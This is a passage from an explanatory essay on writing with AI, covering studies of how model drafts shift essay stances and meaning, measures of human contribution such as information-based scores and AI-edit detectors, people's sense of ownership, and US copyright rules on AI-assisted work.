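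The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in every hundred essays written alone were neutral, about 51 in every hundred by heavy users would be. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone. They also reported just as much struggle, which seems to count against the idea that drafts help people who find writing hard, although those people may have been the most likely to rely on the model. Light users' ratings and essays were similar to those of people who wrote alone.

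Abdulhai and colleagues decided at random who could use the model, but people chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong view about money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who wrote alone would avoid this problem. If light users took sides as often as the control group, the increase in neutral essays under that comparison would be about 34 per cent (68.9 × 27/55), which could well be chance in a study of this size.

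In their second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models the first drafts of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments on each, so the results did not depend on how people chose to use a model. The essays were from 2021, and the students had revised them themselves. The models' instructions ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar. The students had made small changes of many different kinds, while the models made larger ones that mostly moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars. Nobody had told the models which side to take, whereas researchers had done so in the experiments on slanted suggestions.

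Even the grammar edits changed what some essays said. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Told to edit for grammar, Claude Haiku produced a version in which "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the student's comparison and turned a doubt about the cars into a question of timing. An officer who asked only for a grammar check might not think to reread the conclusion.

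### Can a computer measure a change of meaning?

Abdulhai and colleagues measured the size and direction of these changes with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers and is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each essay can then be treated as a point in space, and a revision as an arrow from the old point to the new one. To draw the arrows in two dimensions, the researchers used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the points differ most.

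Distance in this space is only a rough guide to meaning, because embeddings also reflect vocabulary and tone. The language models changed both. When asked for a general revision, for example, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent. Two pages that both recommend charging for parking could be far apart because one is more formal, while "the council should charge" and "the council should not charge" could be close together because they share most of their words. Abdulhai and colleagues found the same pattern with other embedding models, so it does not depend on the choice of one model, but all of them might confuse style with meaning in the same way.

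The researchers also compared how often each word appeared before and after revision. On a scale where 0 means no change, the students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku distorted the essays least of the three models, yet its general revisions averaged 0.476. This confirms that the models replaced many more words than the students did, but it doesn't show whether the new words changed the meaning.

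The finding about neutral essays is based on GPT-4o's classification of each essay as for, against or neutral, which is closer to what a reader would want to know than a measurement based on embeddings. The finding still depends on what one model classifies as neutral, and a neutral essay may accurately report a writer's mixed feelings. The before-and-after examples are more convincing because anyone can read them and see the change, but they cannot show how common such changes are. The three editing models were small and cheap, and larger models may follow a request for grammar edits more closely.

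Abdulhai and colleagues found related differences in professional work. Detection software classed 21 per cent of the 75,000 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, as AI-generated, although the conference forbade such reviews. The researchers compared the reviews of about 9,000 papers that had received one AI-generated review and one written by a person. The AI-generated reviews gave scores one point higher on average. They also paid less attention to whether the research was clear and significant, and more to whether others could reproduce it or scale it up. Differences between papers cannot explain these results, though the reviewers who had AI write their reviews may have been more lenient to begin with. Those reviewers decided whether to submit the review, but the model probably had a large influence on which qualities counted.

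### How people divide the work

A later paper on the BCG consultants examined how they worked with the model. More than 200 of them had completed the same strategic task, according to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. They had to recommend a brand and write a memo to persuade a chief executive. The researchers sorted them into three groups. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, AllMind AI's summary of the findings, gives each group's share.

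- Cyborgs (60 per cent) worked back and forth with the model throughout. The word has its own sense here, since these consultants were talking to an assistant, not choosing among a base model's continuations.
- Centaurs (14 per cent) kept control of the analysis and used the model for selected parts of the work.
- Self-automators (27 per cent) handed over most of the task. MIT Sloan describes them as copying information into the model, modifying it slightly and pasting the results into their work, which is draft-and-approve with very little checking.

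Centaurs were the most likely to recommend the right brand. Their memos were about as persuasive as the cyborgs', while the self-automators' memos were less persuasive. The researchers say in a Fortune article about their study (2026) that centaurs avoided being misled because they used their own judgement to evaluate the model's output.

The cyborgs intervened throughout, yet they were less accurate than the centaurs, who intervened less but did the analysis themselves. Which decisions a person keeps may therefore matter more than how many they make. But the consultants chose their own way of working, so better analysts may simply have preferred to do the analysis. The comparison also includes only about 34 centaurs.

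Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into automation, where the user hands over a task with little further input, and augmentation, where the two work on it together. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that augmentation in the chat app fell from 57 per cent in January 2025 to 52 per cent that November, and PPC Land reports 53 per cent for February 2026. Automation and augmentation only roughly match draft-and-approve and steering. For example, Anthropic counts "edit this email" followed by "make it more casual" as automation, though the second request steers the tone.

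The June edition suggests that the product makes a large difference. In chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. Even when both groups used Anthropic's Sonnet model, Claude Code sessions scored 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale of how much the user left to Claude, so the choice of model doesn't fully explain the gap. However, 13 rounds don't necessarily mean that the person steered the piece, because the first draft may have already settled its argument.

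Experience seems to make people delegate less. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were more likely to work through a task in several rounds and less likely to hand it over in one instruction. Their conversations were also about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude, after allowing for differences in task, model and country. Anthropic concedes that people who had poor results may have stopped using Claude before reaching six months.

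### The cost of checking

Draft-and-approve saves time only if

time to instruct + time to check + time to repair < time to write

A person in a hurry can always save time by checking less. Suppose the parking page makes 20 factual claims, two of which are wrong, and the officer needs five minutes to trace each claim to its source. Checking them all takes 100 minutes, perhaps as long as writing the page. An officer who checks five at random has a 55 per cent chance of finding neither mistake (15/20 × 14/19) and only a 5 per cent chance of finding both.

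Agents make the problem worse because they produce so much. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees now spend time building tools to keep track of the agents. The agents also have to wait for people, which accounts for 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

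The effort of checking also depends on who does it. The town's traffic engineer would see at once that the square does not have 90 spaces, while a new officer would have to go and count. Delegation could make checking harder over time if people lose that kind of knowledge. When Anthropic studied its own staff, it found that some worry about losing the skills they need to write and critique code. In the company's June survey, though, people who delegated heavily were as likely as others to say they were learning more with AI. Anthropic notes that such self-assessments do not rule out a loss of skill.

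The officer can check factual claims against sources, but can't look up whether half a sentence about shopkeepers is enough or whether the page should have considered a trial. To judge either, the officer has to think through the parking question, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

### When a program can check the work

A mathematical proof can be much easier to check than to find. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the cables that join every house in a village using the least total length. The algorithm finds one without making random choices, in time that grows in proportion to the number of links.

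Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified those ideas themselves. This is draft-and-approve applied to ideas, and it works better here than on the parking page because a trained reader can follow a proof step by step and check whether it is valid, even if they could never have thought of it. Simplifying a proof also takes a good understanding of why it works.

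The minimum spanning tree problem shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check one. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have known how to check in linear time whether a given spanning tree has the lowest total weight. It took them more than thirty years longer to work out how to find such a tree in linear time without making random choices.

Sometimes even reading a proof takes too much effort. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to solve certain problems even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs seemed to have been understood by any human yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, told him that the proof felt "like something written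 by someone who's on psychedelics".

People could accept that proof before understanding it because it came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, no matter who wrote it or how confusing it is. According to Anthropic, Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody has to retrace that work to know that the proof is correct.

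Lean can check a proof, but not whether the theorem is the one people intended. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this is fairly easy to confirm because the statement is short: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A theorem about algorithms needs more care. If someone left out the word "minimum" when writing the spanning-tree result in Lean, Lean would accept a proof that an algorithm can find some spanning tree in linear time, a result undergraduates learn. If the definition of a step allowed the algorithm to sort a whole list in one step, the theorem would not apply to real computers. People also have to check the proof for extra, unproved assumptions, though Lean can list the axioms the proof uses.

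The conditions in a statement can matter even when nobody has made a mistake. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which means that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent of a matrix. The two proofs establish different minimum sizes for the calculation, and Aaronson notes that neither covers number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Someone who accepted either proof from its title alone would miss these details.

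Still, the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so Lean greatly reduces what people have to read. Publishing the files also lets others check them. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on the related problem of finding the shortest routes through a network, comes with Lean files that anyone can run.

The officer has no equivalent for the parking page. A program could compare the page's figures with the town's accounts and check that the page covers every option on a list the officer wrote beforehand. But no program can confirm that the page gives the right weight to income and to the shops, because nobody has stated what that weight is. The officer or the councillors have to decide it, and the draft already gives a weight to each.

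## How much of a finished text came from the person?

Two officers who both say they used AI for the parking page may have contributed very different amounts to it. Counting the words each typed would miss most of what a Loom user contributes, because that person types little but makes many choices. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, has a unit that measures both words and choices.

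### Information as surprise

In information theory, an unlikely event carries more information than a likely one. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit. After "The council should", the word "introduce" (40 per cent likely) carries 1.3 bits, "keep" (25 per cent) 2 bits and "test" (10 per cent) 3.3 bits. Researchers call this quantity surprise, though it measures only how improbable the word was. The surprise of a passage is the sum of the surprise of its tokens.

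Choices also carry information. Picking one of eight equally likely continuations carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the choice. An officer who picks from eight continuations at 40 points in a page adds at most 40 × 3 = 120 bits through selection.

The officer reaches 120 only if nobody could have predicted any of the choices. If they pick the first continuation 90 per cent of the time and the other seven equally often, the average information per choice is

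H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = 0.75 bits

which comes to 30 bits for the page. An officer who always takes the first continuation adds nothing. One who approves a finished draft chooses between two options, which carries at most one bit, and only about 0.3 bits if they approve 95 drafts in every hundred.

According to a reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus usually reports selection bits alongside a text, counting 2 bits for each choice of one in four. Another reader objected that this can understate the selection. Someone might get a good text after 4 bits of choices, read a hundred alternatives and find nothing better. If they then published the first text, the count would still be 4 bits. The count is a fair guide to how easily the model could have produced the text, but it can understate how much judgement went into it because it leaves out most of the reading and rejecting.

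### Sixty-five bits for a picture

In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, the essayist Gwern counts the bits in a picture made with the image generator Midjourney. The picture, a staring eye in a jar, appears when a visitor to Gwern's website follows a broken link.

| What Gwern supplied | Bits, at most |
|---|---|
| Over 9,000 earlier ratings, which adapt Midjourney to Gwern's taste | 13 |
| A style reference found on Twitter | 9 |
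| A prompt of about 8 words, or 40 characters | 20 |
| 5 to 10 rounds of choosing the best of four pictures | 20 |
| Erasing about a ninth of the picture and regenerating it | 2 |
| Choosing between two ways of enlarging it | 1 |
| Total | 65 |

A careless blogger who uses the first picture generated from a prompt of one to three words adds under 10 bits of information. Gwern's picture therefore contains about six times as much information from its maker, though Gwern guesses it took closer to a hundred times as much work. Much of that work was spent rejecting pictures that were malformed or missed the point.

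Gwern treats all the figures as upper bounds because the choices were probably quite predictable. If three of the four pictures have mangled hands, almost anyone would choose the fourth, so the choice carries very little information about what Gwern wanted. The figure of 13 bits for the ratings is less secure as an upper bound, because even a yes-or-no rating can carry one bit. The 9,000 ratings could therefore carry far more than 13 bits, although most of that information would be about Gwern's general taste rather than this picture. The total also leaves out the choice of the quotation that the picture illustrates, which may have been the most important decision.

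The 20-bit estimate for the prompt is based on half a bit per character. At that rate, the half-sentence the officer typed into Loom, "but only on market days, because", carries up to 16 bits, slightly more than five choices among eight continuations would. People who know what they want can add information much faster by typing than by choosing.

### A score for the prompt

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use surprise to estimate what share of a text came from the person's prompt. Call the prompt x and the finished text y. The model first computes the probability of the text with no prompt, p(y), and then its probability with the prompt, p(y|x). These give two amounts of surprise:

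I(y) = −log p(y)

I(y|x) = −log p(y|x)

The difference between them is the surprise that the prompt removed. Dividing it by the total gives the human contribution, φ:

φ = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

If the parking page carries 600 bits without the prompt and 450 bits with it, the prompt accounts for 150 bits and φ is 150/600 = 0.25. The prompt makes that exact page 2¹⁵⁰ times more likely. A prompt that made the page certain would score 1, and someone could come close by pasting in the whole page and asking the model to repeat it. A prompt that made no difference would score 0, and one that made the page less likely would score below 0.

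Xie and colleagues tested the measure with 8,000 texts, split equally among news articles, research paper abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. Language models wrote new versions from inputs that contained less and less of the original: the full text to polish, a summary, a title, and a subject of two to four words. The researchers left out the subject for poems because the titles were already so short. The scores followed the expected order for all four kinds of text.

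Three annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of texts, with the inputs behind them, and judged which text in each pair had more human contribution. The majority judgment matched φ's ranking on 95.93 per cent of the pairs. But Xie and colleagues used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements were over pairs that differed by less than 0.2. The result is good evidence that φ can distinguish an article that AI polished from one it wrote from a title, which an annotator could often do from the length of the input alone. It is much weaker evidence that φ could rank two pages that officers had steered slightly differently.

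The score can also change when the person does nothing different. The same title gets a lower φ if the model writes a longer article from it, or if a higher temperature setting makes the model's word choices more random. This is because φ is defined as a share of the finished text and doesn't measure effort.

### When nobody kept the prompt

Xie and colleagues have a second version of the measure for texts whose prompts are unknown. A person could have written all of any given text and asked a model to repeat it, so the person's share could always be close to 100 per cent. The researchers therefore estimate the smallest plausible share.

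They assume that models rarely produce text that is very surprising given the prompt. If b is the most surprise per token that they consider plausible, then a model could have supplied up to N × b bits of a text with N tokens, and the person must have supplied the rest:

minimum φ = (I(y) − N × b) / I(y)

For Llama-3, b is about 0.8 bits per token. If the 600-bit parking page has 600 tokens, the model could have supplied 480 bits, so at least 120 bits, or 0.20 of the total, came from the officer. These estimates matched the annotators' judgments on 92.87 per cent of the same pairs.

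The result is not a strict minimum, however, because Xie and colleagues set b at one standard deviation above the average for outputs from 2,500 real prompts. If the outputs followed a bell curve, about one in six would be more surprising than b allows, and the method would overestimate the person's contribution to those.

### Random codes and missing choices

φ counts how improbable each part of a text is, regardless of how much it matters. If the model gives "not" a one-in-eight chance after "the council should", the word carries 3 bits, even though it reverses the recommendation. Forty random letters and digits carry about 200 bits. An officer could put that many into the prompt as file references and have the model copy them onto the page, which would then carry 800 bits. The prompt would account for the original 150 bits and perhaps 190 of the new ones, raising φ from 0.25 to 0.43.

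Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, tried this with 300 news articles. They added eight random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11, to a request that gave only a title, and told the model to include them. With Llama-3.1, the average score rose from 0.55 to 0.75. On a smaller set of articles, adding the codes raised the score more than replacing the title with a summary did.

Amin and colleagues also scored the same text with and without the codes in the recorded prompt. One set of articles, written by the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged 0.85 with the full prompt and 0.15 without the codes. A company that logs everything and a teacher who sees only part of the prompt could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same essay. Codes also skewed the version that needs no prompt, raising its average estimate from 0.36 to 0.68 when eight were added to the end of each article.

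Xie and colleagues tried to inflate the scores with instructions such as "Always choose words you rarely use", which contained nothing for the model to copy, and found little effect.

A defender of φ could reply that the codes are information from the person. Amin and colleagues accept that the codes count if contribution means every bit in the prompt, and that a code might be the whole point of a laboratory protocol. Xie and colleagues warn against equating information with creativity or originality. The dispute is mainly about how people will interpret the number, and a teacher who hears that an essay is 75 per cent human is unlikely to think of random codes. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* makes a related point about pictures. Meaningless squiggles take many bits to store, but looking closely at one tells a viewer nothing about the rest of the picture.

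The score also depends on which model computes it. A model trained on thousands of council reports would predict the wording of the parking page better, with or without the prompt, and could give a different ratio. When Xie and colleagues used Llama-3 and Mixtral to score text from systems such as GPT-4o, the scores still ranked the four kinds of input in the right order. But Amin and colleagues caution that scores from different model families aren't comparable. An officer's 0.25 can be compared with a colleague's 0.40 from the same model, but it doesn't mean that a quarter of the page is the officer's in any general sense.

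Computing φ from the opening prompt alone leaves out everything the officer did afterwards. Choosing the best of eight continuations makes any given passage at most eight times more likely, so it removes at most 3 bits of surprise. Forty such choices could account for up to 120 of the 450 bits the prompt left unexplained, and including them would raise φ from 0.25 to as much as 0.45.

Writing part of the text by hand can lower a person's score. If the officer types an extra sentence about the neighbouring town, and it carries 60 bits with or without the prompt, the page now carries 660 bits. The prompt still explains only 150 of them, so φ falls to 0.23 even though the officer has done more of the work. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that selecting and editing can be significant creative work, which also matters for legal authorship.

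Finally, a saved prompt does not show who wrote it. The officer may have asked another chatbot for an argument and pasted in the answer. Amin and colleagues prove that if the person's true contribution could be either c or zero, any estimate based only on the prompt and the text must be wrong by at least c/2 in one of the two cases. For a prompt that would score 0.9 if the officer had written it, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.45, which is wrong by 0.45 either way. A better model would not reduce this error, because the prompt and the text are the same in both cases.

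### Estimating how much AI changed

Another approach is to estimate how much AI changed a text that a person wrote. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to do this. Three of the four researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes AI detectors. The team collected texts that people had written before modern language models came out, had three models edit them, and measured how far each edited version was from the original. One measure was the distance between the two texts' embeddings, and the other was based on how many phrases in the edited version had a close match in the original. The detector learned to predict these measurements from the edited version alone.

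EditLens sorted texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2 per cent accuracy. Its scores for edits by the writing assistant Grammarly were lowest for "Fix any mistakes" and among the highest for "Make it more detailed". Three people with long experience of AI writing judged which of two edited versions AI had changed more. They agreed only moderately with each other and with the measurements, at about 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

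Thai and colleagues estimate how heavily AI has edited a text instead of labelling each sentence as human or AI, because neither label fits a sentence that combines a person's idea with an AI's wording. If a person writes a page and an AI paraphrases it, every sentence is like this. The labels do work when the person writes one paragraph and the AI writes the next.

Texts that AI changed in very different ways can still get the same score. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the share of words changed by the average strength of the changes. A page with light changes to 80 per cent of its words could therefore score 0.20 (0.80 × 0.25), the same as a page with heavy changes to 25 per cent (0.25 × 0.80). The detector also reports the two factors separately and marks the words it classifies as changed by AI. Its overall scores closely match those of EditLens.

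Both methods can miss deletions. MixDetect cannot mark a word that has been removed, and the phrase-matching measure in EditLens treats a text as unchanged if AI has only cut parts of it. If the system only removed the officer's paragraph about shopkeepers, both methods could find almost no sign of AI editing.

### Recording how the text was made

Writing logs avoid some of these problems by recording where each piece of text came from. Lee and colleagues labelled every insertion in CoAuthor as the writer's or the model's. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, replayed 1,447 of those sessions and found that writers deleted 7.2 per cent of the characters the model inserted and 9.6 per cent of their own. The rest stayed in the final text. The logs don't record whether writers accepted the model's text uncritically or judged it carefully before inserting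 it.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) uses logs to calculate the share of a text's word sequences that match earlier AI suggestions. The method works whether people ask for a whole story or a phrase, but it misses paraphrased suggestions.

Davalos and Zhang also tested whether the timing and size of insertions could reveal draft-and-approve without any labels. No public dataset contained sessions of people pasting in a whole AI draft and lightly editing it, so they simulated 400. Their software identified nearly all of these and wrongly flagged only one of the 1,447 real sessions. It was much worse at distinguishing real sessions with a lot of AI help from those with little. The near-perfect result is partly circular, because the researchers defined draft-and-approve as pasting large blocks of text and then looked for large blocks. A person who retyped the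 draft at a normal pace could avoid detection.

The three kinds of measure would probably give the following results for the parking page.

| How the officer made the page | φ from the recorded prompt | EditLens score | Writing log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a full page, then had the system rewrite it in a formal style | High | High | Typing, then one large insertion |
| Typed a one-line request and kept the draft | Low | High | One large insertion |
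| Asked for a draft, then put its argument into their own words | Low | Low | Steady typing |

The third officer took the conclusion and reasons from the system, but EditLens and the log would make the page look like the officer's own. A log that included the officer's conversation with the system could correct this. *Humanly* (2026) describes a writing platform that records AI help as well as typing and issues a certificate for the session. The platform records only the help people get inside it, so if an officer consulted a chatbot on their phone, the record would not include it.

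Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, used 638 conversation logs to measure who had decided what the work should be. A language model listed the requirements for each piece of work, which for the parking page might include recommending a one-year trial, and traced who had introduced or prompted each one. The chatbots did 11 to 26 per cent of this goal-setting, depending on the task, and nearly all of the carrying out of the work. Their share of the goal-setting was larger for specific requirements than for overall aims.

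This analysis comes closer to measuring control than a count of bits does, but it relies on goals stated in the conversation. If a draft treats parking as a question of income without making that choice explicit, the analysis may count the choice as only carrying out the officer's request.

People's own impressions of their share are unreliable. When Kim and colleagues showed ten people an analysis of their conversations, their ratings of their own and the AI's contributions shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) cites evidence that people later misremember whether ideas and text came from them or from AI, especially after mixing the two. An officer who wants to disclose their share accurately would do better to keep notes while writing.

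Those notes need not include a percentage. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses AI-assisted research in information theory, argues that a percentage has no stable meaning unless the writer specifies what it measures, such as time or amount of text. Contributions can also depend on each other. A person may restate a problem so that an AI can prove an intermediate result, which the person then uses to finish the proof. The paper recommends describing what each side did. In the note, the officer might write that they chose the one-year trial and supplied the neighbouring town's figures, and that the system wrote most of the sentences.

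## When is the person the author?

An officer who notes that the system wrote most of the sentences may still put their own name on the parking page. Whether they are its author depends on what "author" means. It can mean that they feel the page is theirs, that they get credit for it from other people or under copyright law, or that they have to answer for it if it is wrong. These nearly always go together when someone writes alone, but often don't when they use an AI system. For example, the officer who approved the page may feel it is someone else's work and hold no copyright in it, yet still have to explain its figures to the council.

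### Feeling that a text is one's own

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. Researchers first studied it in workplaces, where employees can feel that a project is theirs although the company owns it. Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks proposed in 2001 that people develop this feeling by controlling a thing, putting effort and something of themselves into it, and getting to know it closely. Someone who writes a page unaided does all three. An officer who steers a page keeps much of the control and reads every sentence, but types little. An officer who approves a draft may have written one line of instructions and read the result once.

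In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, an early experiment with language models, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) studied people writing postcards with GPT-3. Participants did not consider themselves the owners of AI-generated text, but they often signed it without crediting the AI. In the first study, of 30 people, those who had more influence over the text felt more ownership of it. The second, of 96 people, compared the AI with a supposedly human ghostwriter. Participants were more willing to say that the human owned the text, so the gap between who they thought owned it and whose name went on it was wider for human ghostwriters than for AI. Both studies took place before journals had rules on crediting AI, and the authorship of a postcard has few consequences.

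Later experiments measured how much less ownership people feel when AI helps them write. In *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 people wrote an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from the same AI, presented as a writing coach called Emma. On a seven-point scale, they felt 1.03 points less ownership of the proposal than of the email, and 0.85 points less of the cover letter. Writing with help also felt about 0.9 points easier. However, everyone wrote the email alone and the other two texts with help, so some of the drop may be due to the kind of text, since people may feel closer to an email than to a proposal.

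In a fairer comparison from the same experiment, half the participants, chosen at random, gave a sample of their writing, and the system imitated its style. They felt 0.43 points more ownership than the others, although they took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. People apparently feel more ownership of AI suggestions that match their own style.

Another kind of personalisation had the opposite effect. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 46 people to read two opposing articles and write an essay with help from GPT-4.1. For one group, the AI drew only on the passages they had highlighted, and for the other, on the full articles.

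| | AI used the writer's highlights | AI used the full articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the articles highlighted | 45% | 5% |
| AI suggestions accepted | 49% | 31% |
| Edits made | 588 | 1,847 |
| Share of the essay that was unchanged AI text | 92% | 71% |
| Sense of ownership (1 to 7) | 3.72 | 4.80 |

The first group had chosen the AI's evidence, which should have given them more control. But someone who highlights nearly half of an article has not chosen much, and Qin and colleagues think highlighting had become a way of "feeding the AI" instead of understanding the articles. Within this group, people who highlighted more felt less ownership. The study is small, but the results fit the theory, since these writers put less of themselves into the essay and probably knew it less well. The other group's ownership was above the middle of the scale even though the AI wrote 71 per cent of their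 words, so the feeling does not depend only on how much of the text the AI wrote. In CoAuthor, too, the link between ownership and the AI's share of the words was weak.

People seem to keep more of their sense of ownership when tools make them do more. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a system that attached its comments to particular passages. Writers who used the attached comments made more targeted revisions and felt more control and ownership, but had to think harder. The paper also cites an experiment by Joshi and Vogel in which people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the resulting stories, though the effect levelled off as the prompts approached the length of the stories.

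In interviews, writers often mention who began the text. For *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a tool to help people reply to strangers in online mental health communities, and interviewed 15 people who had tried it. The tool could draft a reply or suggest changes to one the person had written. Several of those who edited its drafts described themselves as proofreaders rather than authors. One said, "I thought I was editing a lot of the work done by the AI", and would have preferred to write first and let the tool clean up. Another did write first, and felt that about half the effort was theirs. Kim and colleagues suggest that the order in which the person and the AI contribute matters more than how much each contributes. They base this on a few people's accounts and did not run an experiment that assigned the order, though one would be easy to run.

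Writers also differ in what they want to own. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed 18 creative writers and distinguished between ownership of style, concept and effort. An officer who steered the page towards a one-year trial could reasonably feel that they own the argument but not the prose.

These studies can't fully separate feeling that a text is one's own from taking responsibility for it, because their questionnaires combine the two. *Who Owns the Text?* averages a question about responsibility with three about ownership and connection, and Qin and colleagues include "I am totally accountable for the text" in their scale. A low score could therefore come from someone who accepts full responsibility for a text that doesn't feel like their own, or from someone who feels no responsibility for it.

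### Why a prompt does not make someone an author

Under copyright law, whether a person is the author depends on what they contributed, regardless of whether they feel like the author. The second part of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) sets out how much a person must contribute under American law. The Office had received more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on this question. It concluded that existing law is adequate, that each work must be assessed individually, and that with current technology, prompts alone give a person too little control to be the author.

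The argument starts from the rule that copyright covers the particular words or images that express an idea, but not the idea itself. For example, anyone may recommend a one-year parking trial. Only the sentences arguing for one can have an author in the legal sense, and that author is the person who turned the idea into those sentences.

American courts have long applied this rule to work done for someone else. In a dispute over a sculpture, a court held that commissioning the work and giving the artist detailed suggestions did not make an organisation a joint author. In a case about maps, however, the plaintiff was the author, because the plaintiff's instructions for rescaling and relettering the maps were so precise that the printer only had to transcribe them.

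The Office thinks a prompt is like the suggestions to the sculptor. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) quotes the Office as saying that prompts "function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas" and that users don't control how the system turns them into a result. The same prompt can also produce many different results. Foley's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* discusses one of the Office's examples, a picture of a cat reading a newspaper. The prompt described the scene at some length, but the system determined whatever the prompt left out, including the cat's breed and pose.

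In the US Copyright Office's view, revising a prompt and trying again doesn't make the user an author of the output. The National Law Review quotes the Office's comparison of this to "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains that the Office also rejects "authorship by adoption", the idea that people become authors of an output by accepting it as their own.

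In *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, the lawyer Sookman (2025) calls the conclusion about prompts too broad. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag had told the Office that a prompt should be enough if it is so detailed that the output reflects the person's own original conception. Universal Music Group took the opposite view, comparing the user to someone who asks a musician friend for a pretty love song and then claims to have co-written it.

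I think both comparisons are right, but for different prompts. The officer who typed sixteen words is like the person who wanted a love song. An officer who typed forty sentences and asked the system only to join them up would be closer to the map-maker, because the prompt would have determined nearly everything on the finished page (a φ close to 1). That one prompt can give many results is weaker evidence against authorship than it seems. Software can make a model choose the most probable word every time, so that sixteen words always produce the same page, but the officer would have no more say over its sentences. The officer's control depends on how much the prompt leaves open. The Office also treats the degree of control, rather than predictability, as the issue, and allows that future systems might let prompts control expression well enough.

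### What copyright does protect

A person who uses AI can still hold copyright in their own contribution. The Office recognises three kinds.

- **Human expression that remains visible in the output.** If someone draws a sketch and has a system colour it, their copyright covers the parts of the sketch that people can still see.
- **Creative selection and arrangement.** In the case of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, Mills (2026), in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, explains that the Office protected the text and the arrangement but not the individual AI-generated images.
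- **Creative changes to the output.** According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), the Office believes that some works will qualify if the user picked out regions of an image and regenerated them with new prompts.

Using AI as an assistant does not reduce a person's copyright. The officer who wrote the page alone and asked for comments is the full author, and so is someone who asks for an outline and then writes the text themselves. A detailed prompt may also be copyrightable as a piece of writing, even if its output is not.

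### Two American cases and a Chinese one

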